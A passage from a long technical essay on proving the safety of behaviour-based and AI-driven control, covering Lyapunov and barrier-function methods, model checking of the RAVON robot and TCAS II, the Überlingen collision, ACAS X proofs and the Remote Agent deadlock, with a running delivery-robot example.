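Neither the Uber nor the Cruise crash began with a planner that was too slow for traffic. Harper's claim that world models make machines act too late is therefore much weaker for cars and delivery robots than it was in 2000. However, these are only two cases, which investigators studied closely because they were serious. They can show how a model-based car fails, but not which design fails more often, and nobody has driven a purely behaviour-based car through city streets on a similar scale for comparison.

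The argument from speed still holds for a language model that needs minutes to stand three bottles upright, and for a simulation that has to consider the choices of a crowd. It also holds when a hazard first appears close to the machine's stopping distance. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, the car keeps moving during every processing stage between the sensor and the brakes, and having to identify the object first adds to the delay. A short, direct link from a range sensor to the brakes works better here, even if it sometimes stops the car for a plastic bag.

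The argument from stale information has held up better, because even a faster processor cannot detect a change that the sensors have missed. But it supports a narrower rule than Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model. A robot can keep walls, routes and an instruction to avoid the children's ward in memory for hours, as long as current sensor readings can still stop it. Records of people and vehicles need a margin that grows by the second, and software should not delete them merely because their label changes or an echo does not return. Before an action that could be disastrous if the record is wrong, such as driving off after a collision, the machine needs fresh evidence that the way is clear. If a car's sensors cannot cover the space underneath it, the car should stay where it is until somebody has looked.

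## Can behaviour-based control be proved safe?

A car that stays still until somebody has looked underneath is following a good rule, but an assessor also needs reason to believe that it will always do so. Testing alone cannot provide this. In *A behaviour-based approach to the design of safety-critical systems*, Harper and Winfield (1994) wrote that demonstrating the required reliability by testing would take much more than a billion hours (about 114,000 years). They added that software failures come from design errors already in the program, not from random faults as in hardware. They therefore wanted software whose design an assessor could examine directly, and they thought behaviour-based architectures were promising.

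In a passage that Harper and Winfield quote, Brooks wrote that nobody had yet produced a decent mathematical analysis of his ideas, and that doing so would take very deep insights. Harper's doctoral thesis, *A Rational Methodology for Designing Behaviour Based Systems for Safety Related Applications* (2004), argued that objective certification is possible only if engineers can deduce a system's properties from a theory of its design. Harper and Winfield based their theory on the mathematics of stability.

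### Stability without solving the equations

Lyapunov stability describes how a system behaves near a goal state. The goal is marginally stable if for every distance R there is a distance r such that any path starting within r of the goal stays within R of it for ever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, paths that start close enough converge on it. A marble rolling without friction in a bowl swings back and forth for ever, so the bottom is only marginally stable. With friction, the marble settles and the bottom is asymptotically stable.

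To prove either property, an engineer looks for a Lyapunov function V, a measure of distance from the goal that is zero at the goal and positive at every other state nearby. If V never rises along any path, the goal is marginally stable. If V always falls until the state reaches the goal, the goal is asymptotically stable. The engineer can show that the equations of motion change V in the right direction at every state without solving them. A system may be stable even if nobody can find a suitable V.

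Harper and Winfield treat liveness as asymptotic stability, with the completed task as the goal state. In their terms, a docking module has liveness if every path from the surrounding area ends at the charger.

### Letting the distance grow for a while

Suppose the delivery robot is 2 metres from its charger and rolling away from it at 0.5 m/s. Let V be the squared distance to the charger. The motors can change the robot's acceleration instantly but not its velocity, so V keeps rising until the robot stops. Lyapunov's original theorem therefore cannot prove stability with this V. Engineers often avoid this problem by including speed in V, as in the total energy of a pendulum. Harper and Winfield instead kept V as a measure of position and extended the theorem.

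Their second-order theorem lets V rise for a while if its growth slows fast enough. If V starts at V₀ and rises at an initial rate g, and this rate falls by at least d every second, then V stops rising within g/d seconds and never exceeds

V_max = V₀ + g²/2d.

This has the same form as the formula for braking distance, with V in place of position. For the robot, g is 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2. If d is 1, V reaches 5.5 after one second and peaks at 4 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 6 after two. The robot therefore never gets further than √6, or about 2.45, metres from the charger. The second derivative of a squared distance is 2v² + 2xa, where x is the position, v the velocity and a the acceleration, so the motors must initially accelerate the robot towards the charger at 0.375 m/s².

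While V is falling, the theorem sets no condition on the motors. But V is zero at the charger and can only rise from there. The robot therefore has to arrive at rest, because if it has any speed left, it overshoots, V starts to rise again and the theorem's condition fails at that point.

### Designing a module point by point

Engineers usually begin with a controller and look for a V that proves it stable. Harper and Winfield (2002), in *Direct Lyapunov design*, reversed the order by choosing V first and searching for a controller to fit it. They tried this on a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole that topples unless a controller balances it. The 2006 version of the procedure has six steps:

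1. Model how the machine responds to each possible action.
2. Choose the goal state and the region around it that the module must cover.
3. Lay a grid of points over the region.
4. At each point, select the action that makes the second derivative of V most negative, and record the limits on V's growth.
5. Store the results as a table that gives an action for each point and the states around it.
6. Use the formula for V_max to calculate where the machine must start if it is to stay within the region.

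For example, if the robot's table ends at V = 6 and the limits are those above, an engineer can rely on the module only if V starts at 4 or below. This means the robot has to start within 2 metres of the charger, although the table extends 2.45 metres from it.

Harper and Winfield acknowledged a gap in steps 3 and 4. The calculation covers only the grid points, so it infers the stability of the whole region from examples, a kind of reasoning that Harper's thesis had rejected for safety-related work. They expected the result to hold between the points as long as the machine's motion varied smoothly. An engineer could prove this by bounding how fast the second derivative of V can change. Suppose the derivative is −1 at every grid point along a line and cannot change by more than 3 per metre. If the points are half a metre apart, no state is more than 0.25 metres from one, so the value is at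 most −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 everywhere on the line. If they are a metre apart, it could reach +0.5 between points, and the proof fails.

### Silent modules and protection modules

A module designed this way needs to send a command only when V is rising, and can otherwise stay silent like the modules in Connell's colony-style robots. This silence is essential because a module that always sent a command would permanently block every module below it. Harper and Winfield considered the match between their theorem and Connell's design one of their main breakthroughs.

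When a module takes over, it may push the machine a long way from another module's goal. A detour, for instance, could carry the delivery robot outside the region that its docking table covers. Harper and Winfield reduce this interference by giving higher priority to modules that are active less often. Suppose one module is active 75% of the time and another 12.5%, with unrelated timing. They overlap about 9.4% of the time, and the module with lower priority loses that time. The loss would be 75% of the less active module's activity but only 12.5% of the busier one's, so the less active module gets priority.

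The rule minimises interference, which is different from minimising danger. It rightly gives an emergency stop high priority because the stop is rarely active. In a crowded corridor, however, the avoidance module might be active 75% of the time, while a module that lines the robot up with the lift doors is active 12.5% of the time. The rule would then let the lift module override the avoidance module.

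Protection modules can correct this. Each one takes control when the machine is about to leave the region where an ordinary module is known to work, much like a runtime guard inside the controller. Their priorities are reversed, so lower layers override higher ones. This partly answers Hartley and Pipitone's complaint about subsumption. In the corridor, a protection module for the avoidance layer could overrule the lift module. But it only keeps the avoidance module within its operating limits, so somebody still has to show that the robot cannot hit anyone within those limits.

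### A simulated Cessna

Harper and Winfield tested the full method on a simulated Cessna 182, a light aircraft. The controller had to bring it to straight and level flight at 67 m/s, about 150 miles an hour, from various starting conditions. The lower layer controlled velocity and was always active. The upper layer levelled the aircraft and acted only when necessary. Protection modules enforced limits such as a minimum airspeed.

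All the plotted attitude paths ended in a small region around level flight. Some moved away from it before turning back, the case the second-order theorem was designed to cover. The aircraft's velocities became noisy as they approached the goal. Harper and Winfield suggested that the velocity modules, which were always active, responded to every disturbance from the other modules.

They acknowledged the experiment's limits. It tested only liveness, because the design procedure had no step for avoiding hazards, and they had inferred stability from grid points. They also accepted that the same tables might not work on a real aircraft. The simulation assumed that actuators respond instantly. If the delivery robot's motors took half a second to respond, for example, it would coast to 2.25 metres from the charger before they took effect. V would peak at about 7.6 instead of 6, and the robot would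 leave the region that its table covers.

The result also falls short of Harper and Winfield's own definition of liveness, which they equated with asymptotic stability. The aircraft as a whole achieved only marginal stability, which they attributed to interference between modules. A pilot might be happy with an aircraft that stays close to level flight, and an engineer could accept this by defining the goal as a small region. The engineer would then need to prove how large that region is, and the theorems for individual modules do not give its size.

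### Taking turns without drifting away

Interference can also make the whole system unstable. Suppose a steering module takes control when V is 4 and reduces it to 2, and a detour module then raises it to 5. On the next cycle, the steering module halves V to 2.5 and the detour module raises it to 6.25. The robot gets further from its goal each cycle, even though the steering module works properly every time.

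In *Unifying Behavior-Based Control Design and Hybrid Stability Theory*, Djapic, Farrell and Dong use a condition from the theory of systems that switch between controllers to prevent switching from causing instability. Each behaviour has its own Lyapunov function, whose value when the behaviour takes over must be no higher than it was the previous time that behaviour took over. The number of switches in any finite period must also be finite. Djapic and colleagues proved that two behaviours, one controlling position and the other only speed, could meet the condition, and simulated a 60-second mission with five switches.

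When the machine switches behaviours, the method sets the starting command equal to the machine's current state so that the switch does not add a sudden error. But nothing controls the machine's position while the speed behaviour is active. Where people are nearby, an engineer would need a separate proof about where the machine can go.

### Why an unstable hazard can still be dangerous

Harper and Winfield proposed treating safety as instability around a hazard. They reasoned that if a goal is a state that paths converge on, a hazard should be a state that paths move away from. This approach required a second-order instability theorem, which they had not yet proved.

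A simple system shows that the two are different. Put a hazard at the origin of a plane and let the state move according to

x′ = x, y′ = −y,

where the dash means rate of change. The horizontal distance grows as x₀eᵗ while the vertical distance shrinks as y₀e⁻ᵗ. The origin is unstable, because any path that starts even slightly to one side of the vertical axis eventually runs away from it. But a path that starts at (0, 1) runs straight down the axis towards the hazard. It is 0.37 from the origin after one second and 0.05 after three.

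Starting slightly to one side of the axis, as a real machine might, makes little difference. A path from one metre up and one millimetre to the side comes within 4.5 centimetres of the origin before it turns away, so if the hazard were a person, the robot would hit them.

Instability means only that some paths that start near the hazard leave its neighbourhood, whereas safety requires that no path from the permitted starting states ever reaches the hazard. In their plans for future work, Harper and Winfield described a theorem that the state never comes closer to a hazard than some calculable distance. Such a theorem would prove safety, but it would have to establish a much stronger property than instability.

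### Barrier functions

A barrier function supplies what is missing. It assigns a number B to every state in such a way that the machine can never cross from the safe side to the hazardous side. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, give a general definition for systems that move in steps. In its simplest form, it has three conditions:

1. B is zero or less at every starting state.
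2. B is greater than zero at every hazardous state.
3. If B is zero or less now, it is still zero or less after the next step, whatever disturbance occurs.

The machine starts on the safe side of a boundary and no single step can take it across, so it never reaches a hazard. If the hazard in the plane is a circle of radius 0.5 around the origin, the function B = 0.125 − |xy| can define this boundary. The product xy stays constant along every path, because x grows by the same factor as y shrinks, and |xy| is less than 0.125 everywhere inside the circle. Any path that starts with |xy| at 0.125 or more therefore stays outside the circle. For example, a machine that starts one metre above the origin is safe if it is also at least 12.5 centimetres to either side, a distance that can't be calculated from the instability of the origin alone.

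The runtime guard's stopping rule for the delivery robot amounts to a barrier function. If a person is standing d metres ahead and the robot must stop at least half a metre short, then at speed v, with brakes that act at once and slow it by a, the function is

B = v²/2a + 0.5 − d.

Full braking keeps B constant because the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the gap to the person. The robot must therefore start braking before B rises above zero. AEGIS, a safety layer for vision-language-action models, relies on the same principle.

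A Lyapunov function can sometimes also serve as a barrier. In the docking example, V never exceeds 6, so if a staircase begins 3 metres from the charger, the second-order theorem already proves that the robot will not fall down it. Harper and Winfield thus had a way to prove safety from hazards outside a module's region, but this method cannot prove that a person standing between the robot and the charger is safe.

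A barrier function does not prove liveness, meaning that the robot will eventually reach its goal. If a person stands on the direct line to the charger, the robot may brake and stay stopped. Some researchers therefore look for a single certificate that covers both reaching the goal and avoiding hazards on the way, as in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026).

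### How the tables grow

Harper and Winfield hoped to store their tables in simple logic chips instead of running software on microprocessors. In their example, each input has 4 bits, which gives 16 levels. A table with two variables therefore has 256 entries (16²), and an assessor could check every one.

The simulated aircraft had nine variables: three angles, three rates of rotation and three velocities. A single table for all of them would need 16⁹ entries, about 69 billion. Separate modules need much smaller tables because each uses only the variables relevant to its task. A table for six variables needs about 17 million entries, and one for three needs 4,096.

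But 16 levels are very coarse. Heading, for example, would change in steps of 22.5 degrees. A finer grid would also make it easier to prove that a module is stable between grid points. However, doubling the number of levels makes a nine-variable table 512 times as large, so the hardware loses the simplicity that made it attractive.

### Checking every state of RAVON

Proetzsch, Berns and colleagues at the University of Kaiserslautern checked the connections between modules instead. They used model checking, in which a program explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach and tests whether a required property always holds. Their robot, RAVON, was a 400-kilogram off-road vehicle with a top speed of 3 m/s. In *Formal Verification of Safety Behaviours of the Outdoor Robot RAVON*, they checked the part of its behaviour network that slows or stops it near obstacles and on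 steep slopes.

RAVON's modules do not simply override one another. The network averages their commands, weighted by how active each module is. If a higher layer requests 3 m/s with an activity of 0.25 and a slowing module requests zero with an activity of 0.75, the result is 0.75 m/s. The eight specifications included these:

- the output speed never exceeds the requested speed;
- the robot is not slowed without a reason;
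- the output speed is zero when a sensor reading shows a very near obstacle or a very steep tilt.

With 8-bit numbers, the model had 33.5 million reachable states, and checking all eight specifications took 8.85 seconds. The team then generated the robot's code from the program they had checked. They also considered letting the most active module take full control instead of averaging. Model checking showed that the robot would then stop without slowing down first or could exceed the requested speed, depending on the implementation. This is good evidence that such tools can find design faults in the interactions between modules, which were the main worry about behaviour-based control.

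The proof covers what the network does with a distance reading, but the reading may be wrong. Kiekbusch (2016), in *Analysis and Verification of Complex Robot Systems using Behaviour-Based Control*, added faulty sensors and faulty sensor software to the model. She found that a slowing module could stay inactive with an obstacle in front of the robot, and that a fault at any stage between the sensor and the module might be the cause. By ruling out faults one at a time, she could find the conditions under which the module must respond. A safety case could use these conditions as requirements for the sensors.

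Size is the main obstacle to extending this to a whole robot. RAVON's network had more than 400 components. The model of one small group, which handled data from a laser scanner, had 13,371 states and took seconds to check. The model of the group around it had 876 million, and checking it took 6.6 hours and more than 200 gigabytes of memory. Kiekbusch reduced the memory to about 60 gigabytes by leaving out calculations that nothing else in the model used. *Tool-Assisted Verification of Behaviour Networks* (Armbrust, Kiekbusch and colleagues) automated part of the work and applied it to an autonomous excavator, but this does not stop the number of states from growing.

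### Predicting the odds of a mission

Damian Lyons of Fordham University, Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology and their colleagues avoided listing states. They were interested in missions like searching an evacuated building for a biological weapon, where a robot may get only one attempt. Their tool translates a behaviour-based program into equations for how each variable changes in one cycle. It then applies these equations, cycle after cycle, to a probability distribution for the robot's position, using measured errors in the robot's movement. The operator might require at least an 80% chance of reaching a room within a time limit.

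They compared the predictions with a real four-wheeled robot:

| Mission | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Follow waypoints up a ramp, along a hallway and into a room | 72% | 28 of 40 runs (70%) |
| Find a red bucket in a room within 60 seconds | 85% | 88 of 106 runs (83%) |

The agreement is impressive, and few other proofs about behaviour-based robots have been tested on a physical machine. However, the first result came from only 40 runs, so it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 56% and 84%. The model for that mission also contained no walls, yet in most of the failures the robot got stuck at a corner. The tool did correctly identify the waypoint near that corner as the riskiest, so the operator would have known where to improve the program.

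Both missions tested liveness. The method can also express safety requirements, such as that two robots never come within a certain distance of each other. But a safety-critical machine would need far smaller probabilities of failure than these trials could check. According to *Establishing A Priori Performance Guarantees for Robot Missions*, all such methods can at best approximate a real robot's performance, because no algorithm can solve the underlying verification problem in every case.

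### Certificates for learned controllers

A Lyapunov or barrier function can certify a neural network's behaviour, even though nobody can read the network as they could read one of Harper and Winfield's tables. Researchers often train the controller and the certificate together in a loop. A learner proposes both, and a falsifier searches for a state where the certificate's conditions fail. If it finds one, the learner trains on this counterexample and tries again. When the falsifier finds no more counterexamples, a separate program tries to prove that none exist.

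In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train a network to imitate a conventional controller, train a second network to act as its Lyapunov function V, and then train the two together. Some of their Lyapunov networks have a structure that guarantees V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, so they only have to prove that V decreases over time.

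For that proof, they divide the region into boxes. In each box, an optimisation program calculates an upper bound on the change in V from one step to the next. If this bound is negative in every box, V falls throughout the region. This closes the gap in Harper and Winfield's method because the calculation also covers the states between grid points. Ledesma Martin and Pauli still exclude a small area around the goal, where the fall in V becomes too small to verify reliably. They therefore cannot prove convergence to the exact goal, but the engineer chooses the size of the excluded area in advance, unlike in the Cessna experiment.

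They tested the method on a path-following system and an inverted pendulum, the kind of problem Harper and Winfield had used to try their own method in 2002. These are small systems with known equations. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) handles unknown equations by first estimating them from recorded data, so its guarantee depends on how well the estimate matches the real machine.

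According to *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), exact verification can be hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. The paper instead calculates ranges that are certain to contain the network's outputs. This is faster, but wide ranges can make a safe controller fail verification.

Alavi and colleagues got much further with systems that are monotone, meaning that a higher state or input never leads to a lower state later. Road traffic can behave like this, since adding cars to one road does not reduce the number on the next. If the hazard is too much of something, such as too many cars, the highest corner of a box is its worst case, so the program can check that corner instead of sampling the whole box. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659.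 At 16 levels per variable, a table for the traffic network would need more than 10^1,200 entries.

A robot among people does not fit this pattern as easily. If someone is standing halfway along a corridor, positions near the middle are dangerous for the robot to occupy but positions further on are safe, so a higher position value is not always worse. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which may extend the method to more machines.

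Language models may make certificates easier to find. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes them, and automatic solvers and the proof checker Lean verify them. This check removes the need to trust the language model, but the result still depends on the equations used to describe the machine. An engineer can write these equations for a delivery robot that brakes according to its speed and a measured distance. For a policy that steers from camera images, the engineer would also need a model of how the corridor and everyone in it might appear in those images.

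## What does a proof about a reasoning system show?

Engineers can prove things about written rules that they cannot yet prove about a policy that steers from camera images, because the rules contain no images. For example, they can prove that a program never starts the wheels while its record lists the path as "occupied". Whether this keeps anyone safe depends on facts outside the program, such as whether the record matches the actual path.

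### Harper's two kinds of theory

Harper divided the knowledge behind an engineered system into two parts. "Natural science" explains and predicts how things behave, whatever technology the engineer uses. For most systems it comes from physics, but for AI Harper looked to psychology and biology. "Design science" covers how to describe a system and how to turn an abstract description into a working product.

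Harper considered formal methods part of design science, so he thought they could not show that the specified behaviour was right. Every formal proof starts from unproved axioms, and in a design proof these include the required behaviour.

The two kinds of theory also have different standards of proof. Once engineers prove that a program matches its specification, the proof holds permanently, but only for that version of the program. Theories about the world can always be refuted by new evidence, a view Harper took from the philosopher Karl Popper. He thought they were still useful, because airliners' flight controls rely on Newton's mechanics even though Einstein's relativity is more complete. He wanted safety engineers to discuss how many attempts at refutation a theory of intelligent behaviour should survive before they rely on it, but he did not propose a number.

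### Writing down what TCAS II should do

Harper's example was TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System on airliners. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and advises the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) described a formal specification of the system that became the official one. In the later journal version, Harper counted about five pages on controlling a process such as collision avoidance and about 20 on the specification language. He called this a crude measure, but thought it might show which kind of theory researchers put first.

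The shorter part contains much of what safety depends on. Leveson and colleagues explained that eliminating near misses could be a goal of TCAS II but not a requirement, because no system could achieve it. The software relies on measurements of other aircraft's positions, which may be late or inaccurate. It also acts only through the pilot, who may respond slowly or not at all.

Nobody can prove such assumptions from the specification, but people who know about flying can judge them if they can read it. The team first wrote the specification's conditions in predicate calculus, a standard logical notation, which the outside reviewers could not follow. The team then rewrote the conditions as tables of true and false values, and found some of its own logical errors while doing so. Experts who knew little or nothing about computers read the new version and found more errors. They could check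 the specification against their knowledge of aviation, whereas a proof would only have shown that the code matched the specification.

### Conflicts, gaps and a typing error

Some faults in a specification can be found without any knowledge of the world. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements* defines two useful checks for them, completeness and consistency. A specification is complete if it gives a response to every possible input and sequence of inputs, and consistent if it contains no conflicting requirements or unintended choices.

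Suppose the delivery robot's range-finder reports that the path is clear or occupied, or returns no reading, and an engineer drafts three rules:

1. If the path is clear and the battery is charged, drive to the destination.
2. If the path is occupied, stop.
3. If the battery is low, drive to the charger.

| Range-finder | Battery charged | Battery low |
|---|---|---|
| clear | drive to destination | drive to charger |
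| occupied | stop | rules 2 and 3 conflict |
| no reading | no rule applies | drive to charger |

A program can find the conflict and the gap. But it will accept the bottom right-hand entry, because exactly one rule applies there, even though that rule makes the robot move without any information about what is in front of it. Someone who knows what a missing reading can mean has to notice this problem.

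In *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (1998), Chan, Anderson and colleagues applied model checking to part of a draft TCAS II specification. They confirmed that an early version allowed the system to either raise or lower its sensitivity under the same conditions. They also checked a rule that TCAS must never tell a pilot to descend faster when the aircraft is below 1,450 feet. The draft broke this rule because somebody had typed "greater than" instead of "less than or equal to".

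The model checker also found a three-step sequence that led to contradictory instructions. TCAS advised the pilot to descend, then to descend faster, and then to climb, but the display still showed a target descent rate of at least 1,500 feet a minute. As far as Chan and colleagues knew, nobody had noticed this before. They had only preliminary drafts, so they did not know whether later versions contained the same faults.

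The method revealed these serious errors before they could hurt anyone. But Chan and colleagues could not verify that two aircraft would avoid a collision if both pilots followed the advice. Their model included the system's logic but did not realistically represent how pilots respond or aircraft move.

### The pilot who did not follow the advice

A later accident involving TCAS II showed that a specification can be unsafe without being contradictory. In July 2002 an airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told the airliner's crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The cargo jet's crew were also descending, as their own TCAS had advised.

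The software could reverse its advice during an encounter, but only under restrictive conditions. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, explains that version 7 kept its original advice as long as that advice would work if the pilot followed it, so TCAS could keep recommending a manoeuvre while the pilot did the opposite. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) adds that the software would not reverse its advice while the converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. The EUROCONTROL document lists the reversal flaw as a contributory factor at Überlingen and in a 2001 accident near Yaizu in Japan.

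A program could have implemented these rules perfectly. The fault was in the assumption that pilots would respond promptly and correctly. Around Boston, most did not, and a fairly high percentage moved the wrong way.

Zeitlin and colleagues estimated the danger from two events at one European airline. They multiplied the rate of such events per flight hour by the chance that one ends in a collision and by Europe's 12.5 million annual flight hours:

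(4.7 × 10⁻⁶) × (4.6 × 10⁻³) × (12.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 0.27 collisions a year,

or about one every four years. Two events are very little data. The 95% range they give for the event rate would put the figure anywhere from one collision a year to one in 30 years, if the chance of collision is right.

The proposed correction made TCAS monitor the aircraft's own vertical speed and stop assuming that the pilot was complying when the measurements showed otherwise. In simulations of this type of encounter, the correction cut near mid-air collisions by 46%. But if about 99% or more of pilots followed the advice, the old logic would have been slightly safer. Which specification is better therefore depends on how pilots behave, which can only be determined by observing them.

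Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, evaluated the corrected version 7.1 in a 2009 report, using more than eight million simulated encounters. The other change in version 7.1 also concerned people, because some pilots had responded to an instruction to "adjust vertical speed" by adjusting it the wrong way.

### Putting the aircraft into the proof

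Harper drew the boundary between the two sciences too sharply, because a formal proof can include a theory of how things move. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) includes the equations of flight in its proof about the successor to TCAS. It defines the hazard as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

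ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores so large that checking it directly would involve at least half a trillion cases. Researchers have instead proved at which positions and speeds each piece of advice is safe. Earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft flew in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues treated the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre unhelpfully, and proved that from certain starting conditions there is always a manoeuvre that avoids the hazard.

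The proof still needs a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can climb or dive, since nobody can guarantee escape from a much more agile one. Even if a safe manoeuvre exists, the pilot may not make it.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives a theorem about a simpler model of ACAS X, which has roughly this form:

(start ∧ L) → [((advise; check L) ∪ keep; accelerate; move)*] no collision.

L is the condition that the current advice is safe. The star means that the cycle in brackets can repeat any number of times. In each cycle, the system either issues new advice that passes the check or keeps the old advice, the pilot accelerates accordingly, and both aircraft move. By the theorem, if L holds at the start, no sequence of cycles leads to a collision.

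*Refactoring-as-Propositions* transfers this theorem from one mathematical description of the safe region to another without a full new proof. Harper had pointed out that a changed design needs a new proof, and this method reduces that work. The theorem still depends on the same assumptions, however, and according to the paper the ACAS X models are safe only under assumptions about such things as the pilot's reaction time. Harper's main point still holds in a modified form, which is that formal methods can prove behaviour safe in the world provided somebody supplies a correct theory of the relevant part of the world.

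### Six states of the delivery robot

A small model check shows what happens when that theory leaves out faulty sensors. Suppose the engineer repairs the draft rules so that the robot drives only when its latest reading is "clear". The model omits the battery and records whether a person is in the path, whether the latest reading was "clear" and whether the wheels are turning, which gives eight (2³) possible states.

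Two kinds of event can happen in any order. A person can step into or out of the path, or the robot can take a reading and immediately set its wheels to match. The robot starts in state A, and the model checker follows both events from every state it reaches:

| State | Person in path | Latest reading | Wheels | After a person steps in or out | After a new reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | clear | stopped | B | C |
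| B | yes | clear | stopped | A | D |
| C | no | clear | turning | E | C |
| D | yes | occupied | stopped | F | D |
| E | yes | clear | turning | C | D |
| F | no | occupied | stopped | D | C |

The search ends after six states because no event leads to a new one. The two states it never reaches are those in which the robot drives although its latest reading is "occupied", so the search proves that the robot never does this.

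People want the wheels never to turn while somebody is in the path. The model checker finds that this requirement fails in state E, when the robot has set off from A to C and a person then steps in. No rule can prevent this, because a person can always step in just after a reading. The engineer has to accept a weaker requirement, that the wheels are stopped after each new reading if somebody is in the path. This holds, because a new reading in B, D or E always leads to D. Between readings, the robot relies on the distance margins of its runtime guard.

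If the range-finder sometimes misses a person, a new reading in B, D or E can lead to E, with the robot driving towards somebody. The model checker still finds the same six states, so the robot never drives against its own reading, but the weaker requirement about people fails. The proof about readings still holds because it relates the robot's driving only to its readings, not to where people are.

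### The Remote Agent

NASA tried these methods on the Remote Agent, AI software that controlled the probe Deep Space 1 for a short experiment in May 1999. A planner scheduled tasks, an executive carried them out, and a third component diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. Gat, who described the three-layer robot designs, had developed the language the executive was written in.

In 1997 a NASA group used the model checker SPIN on part of the Remote Agent's executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that they reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, but each search of it took 20 seconds or less.

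They checked two main requirements. A task must release everything it has locked before it ends. A task that relies on a condition, such as a camera staying on, must eventually stop if that condition fails. Using SPIN, they found five errors, four of which broke these requirements, while the fifth only wasted time. The developers said testing would probably not have found them.

One error was in a module that compared the spacecraft's condition with what the tasks needed. It could fail as follows:

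1. The module finds nothing wrong.
2. It checks whether anything has changed in the meantime, finds that nothing has, and decides to sleep until the next signal.
3. Before it falls asleep, something changes and the signal arrives.
4. The module goes to sleep and misses the signal.

The group recommended preventing any interruption between the check and the sleep.

On 17 May 1999 the Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft. The next morning, after the Remote Agent had met 70% of its objectives, its executive stopped responding. Two of the executive's tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. This happened because one task had missed a signal, through the same kind of mistake that SPIN had found two years earlier in a different part of the program. More than 300 hours of testing on the ground had not triggered the mistake, because it needed very unlucky timing.

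The NASA group then tried to find the fault without being told where it was. One team picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and another built a model from them and demonstrated the deadlock over a weekend. The mission team had already located the fault. A further run that Friday met the remaining objectives.

This is strong evidence that model checking finds errors that tests miss, and that a proof covers only the software somebody checked. Programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 work ended, and that work was meant to evaluate the method rather than the whole Remote Agent. Havelund and colleagues also simplified the program by hand and acknowledged that this might have left some errors out of their model.

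All four serious errors concerned the coordination of tasks, not the quality of the plans. Programmers can forbid interruptions between the moment a task checks a condition and the moment it goes to sleep. The delivery robot has a similar gap between one sensor reading and the next, but programmers can't prevent a person from stepping in during that time.

### Proving what an agent chooses

In 2000 Ladkin knew of no way to verify a system's "intelligence". A group led by Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis at the University of Liverpool later developed one for agents that store beliefs and goals explicitly and select actions with written rules. *Verifying autonomous systems*, by Fisher, Dennis and Webster, defines autonomous systems as those that decide for themselves what to do, and concentrates on the choices an agent makes.

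In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues check the decision-making component on its own and leave the machine's physical motion to a separate analysis. Engineers had traditionally described both in a single model, which becomes unmanageable as the decisions grow more complex.

For the delivery robot, the model checker would supply every combination of beliefs, true or false, that the sensors could produce, and explore what the agent does with each. It might prove that the agent never chooses to drive while it believes somebody is in the path. It could also prove something about purpose, for example that when the agent believes its route is blocked, it always looks for another or calls for help. These results answer part of Ladkin's challenge because they concern the agent's decisions, not just the program's internal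 state.

In slides also titled *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher recommends a division of labour that resembles the one in many current robots: machine learning recognises patterns, symbolic agents make decisions, and runtime checks flag bad behaviour. This arrangement gives strong evidence about the decisions, but an assessor still needs evidence that the learned part supplies true beliefs.

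### Once in a hundred days

Suppose engineers have proved that the delivery robot's planner drives through a crossing only when it believes the way is clear. The robot meets 100 occupied crossings a day, and its detector wrongly reports one in 10,000 of them as clear. The expected number of times it drives into an occupied path is

100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 a day,

or about once in 100 days. A hospital with 50 such robots can expect one every two days. The planner follows its rules on every occasion, so a better planner of the same kind would change nothing.

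How much a second detector helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's. If two detectors each miss one person in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million crossings, or about once in 2,700 years for one robot. But both may fail for the same reason, such as a person standing behind a trolley. If the second detector also misses just 1% of the people the first one misses for such shared reasons, the robot will drive into an occupied path about once in 27 years, even though the proof about the planner is the same.

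Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, find the same dependence in a car's emergency brake. They express its safety as

EB(S) ⊆ S,

where S is the set of situations that count as safe and EB is the effect of emergency braking. The formula means that braking from any situation in S leads to another situation in S. Even if engineers prove this, the car has to work out its situation from its sensors, and a missed or wrongly classified object can cause an accident. The Uber software, for example, never classified the woman it hit as a pedestrian, so a proved rule about braking for pedestrians would not have applied to her.

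Rueß and Burton suggest attaching a level of confidence to each object in the car's model and to the claim that none of the objects is a "ghost". A planner could then require more confidence before a dangerous action than before a harmless one. This is better than treating every belief as certain, but it adds another quantity that the proof must assume is accurate. If a detector reports 99.99% confidence and is wrong one time in 100, the planner will take risks that its designers meant to forbid.

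### What does "clear" refer to?

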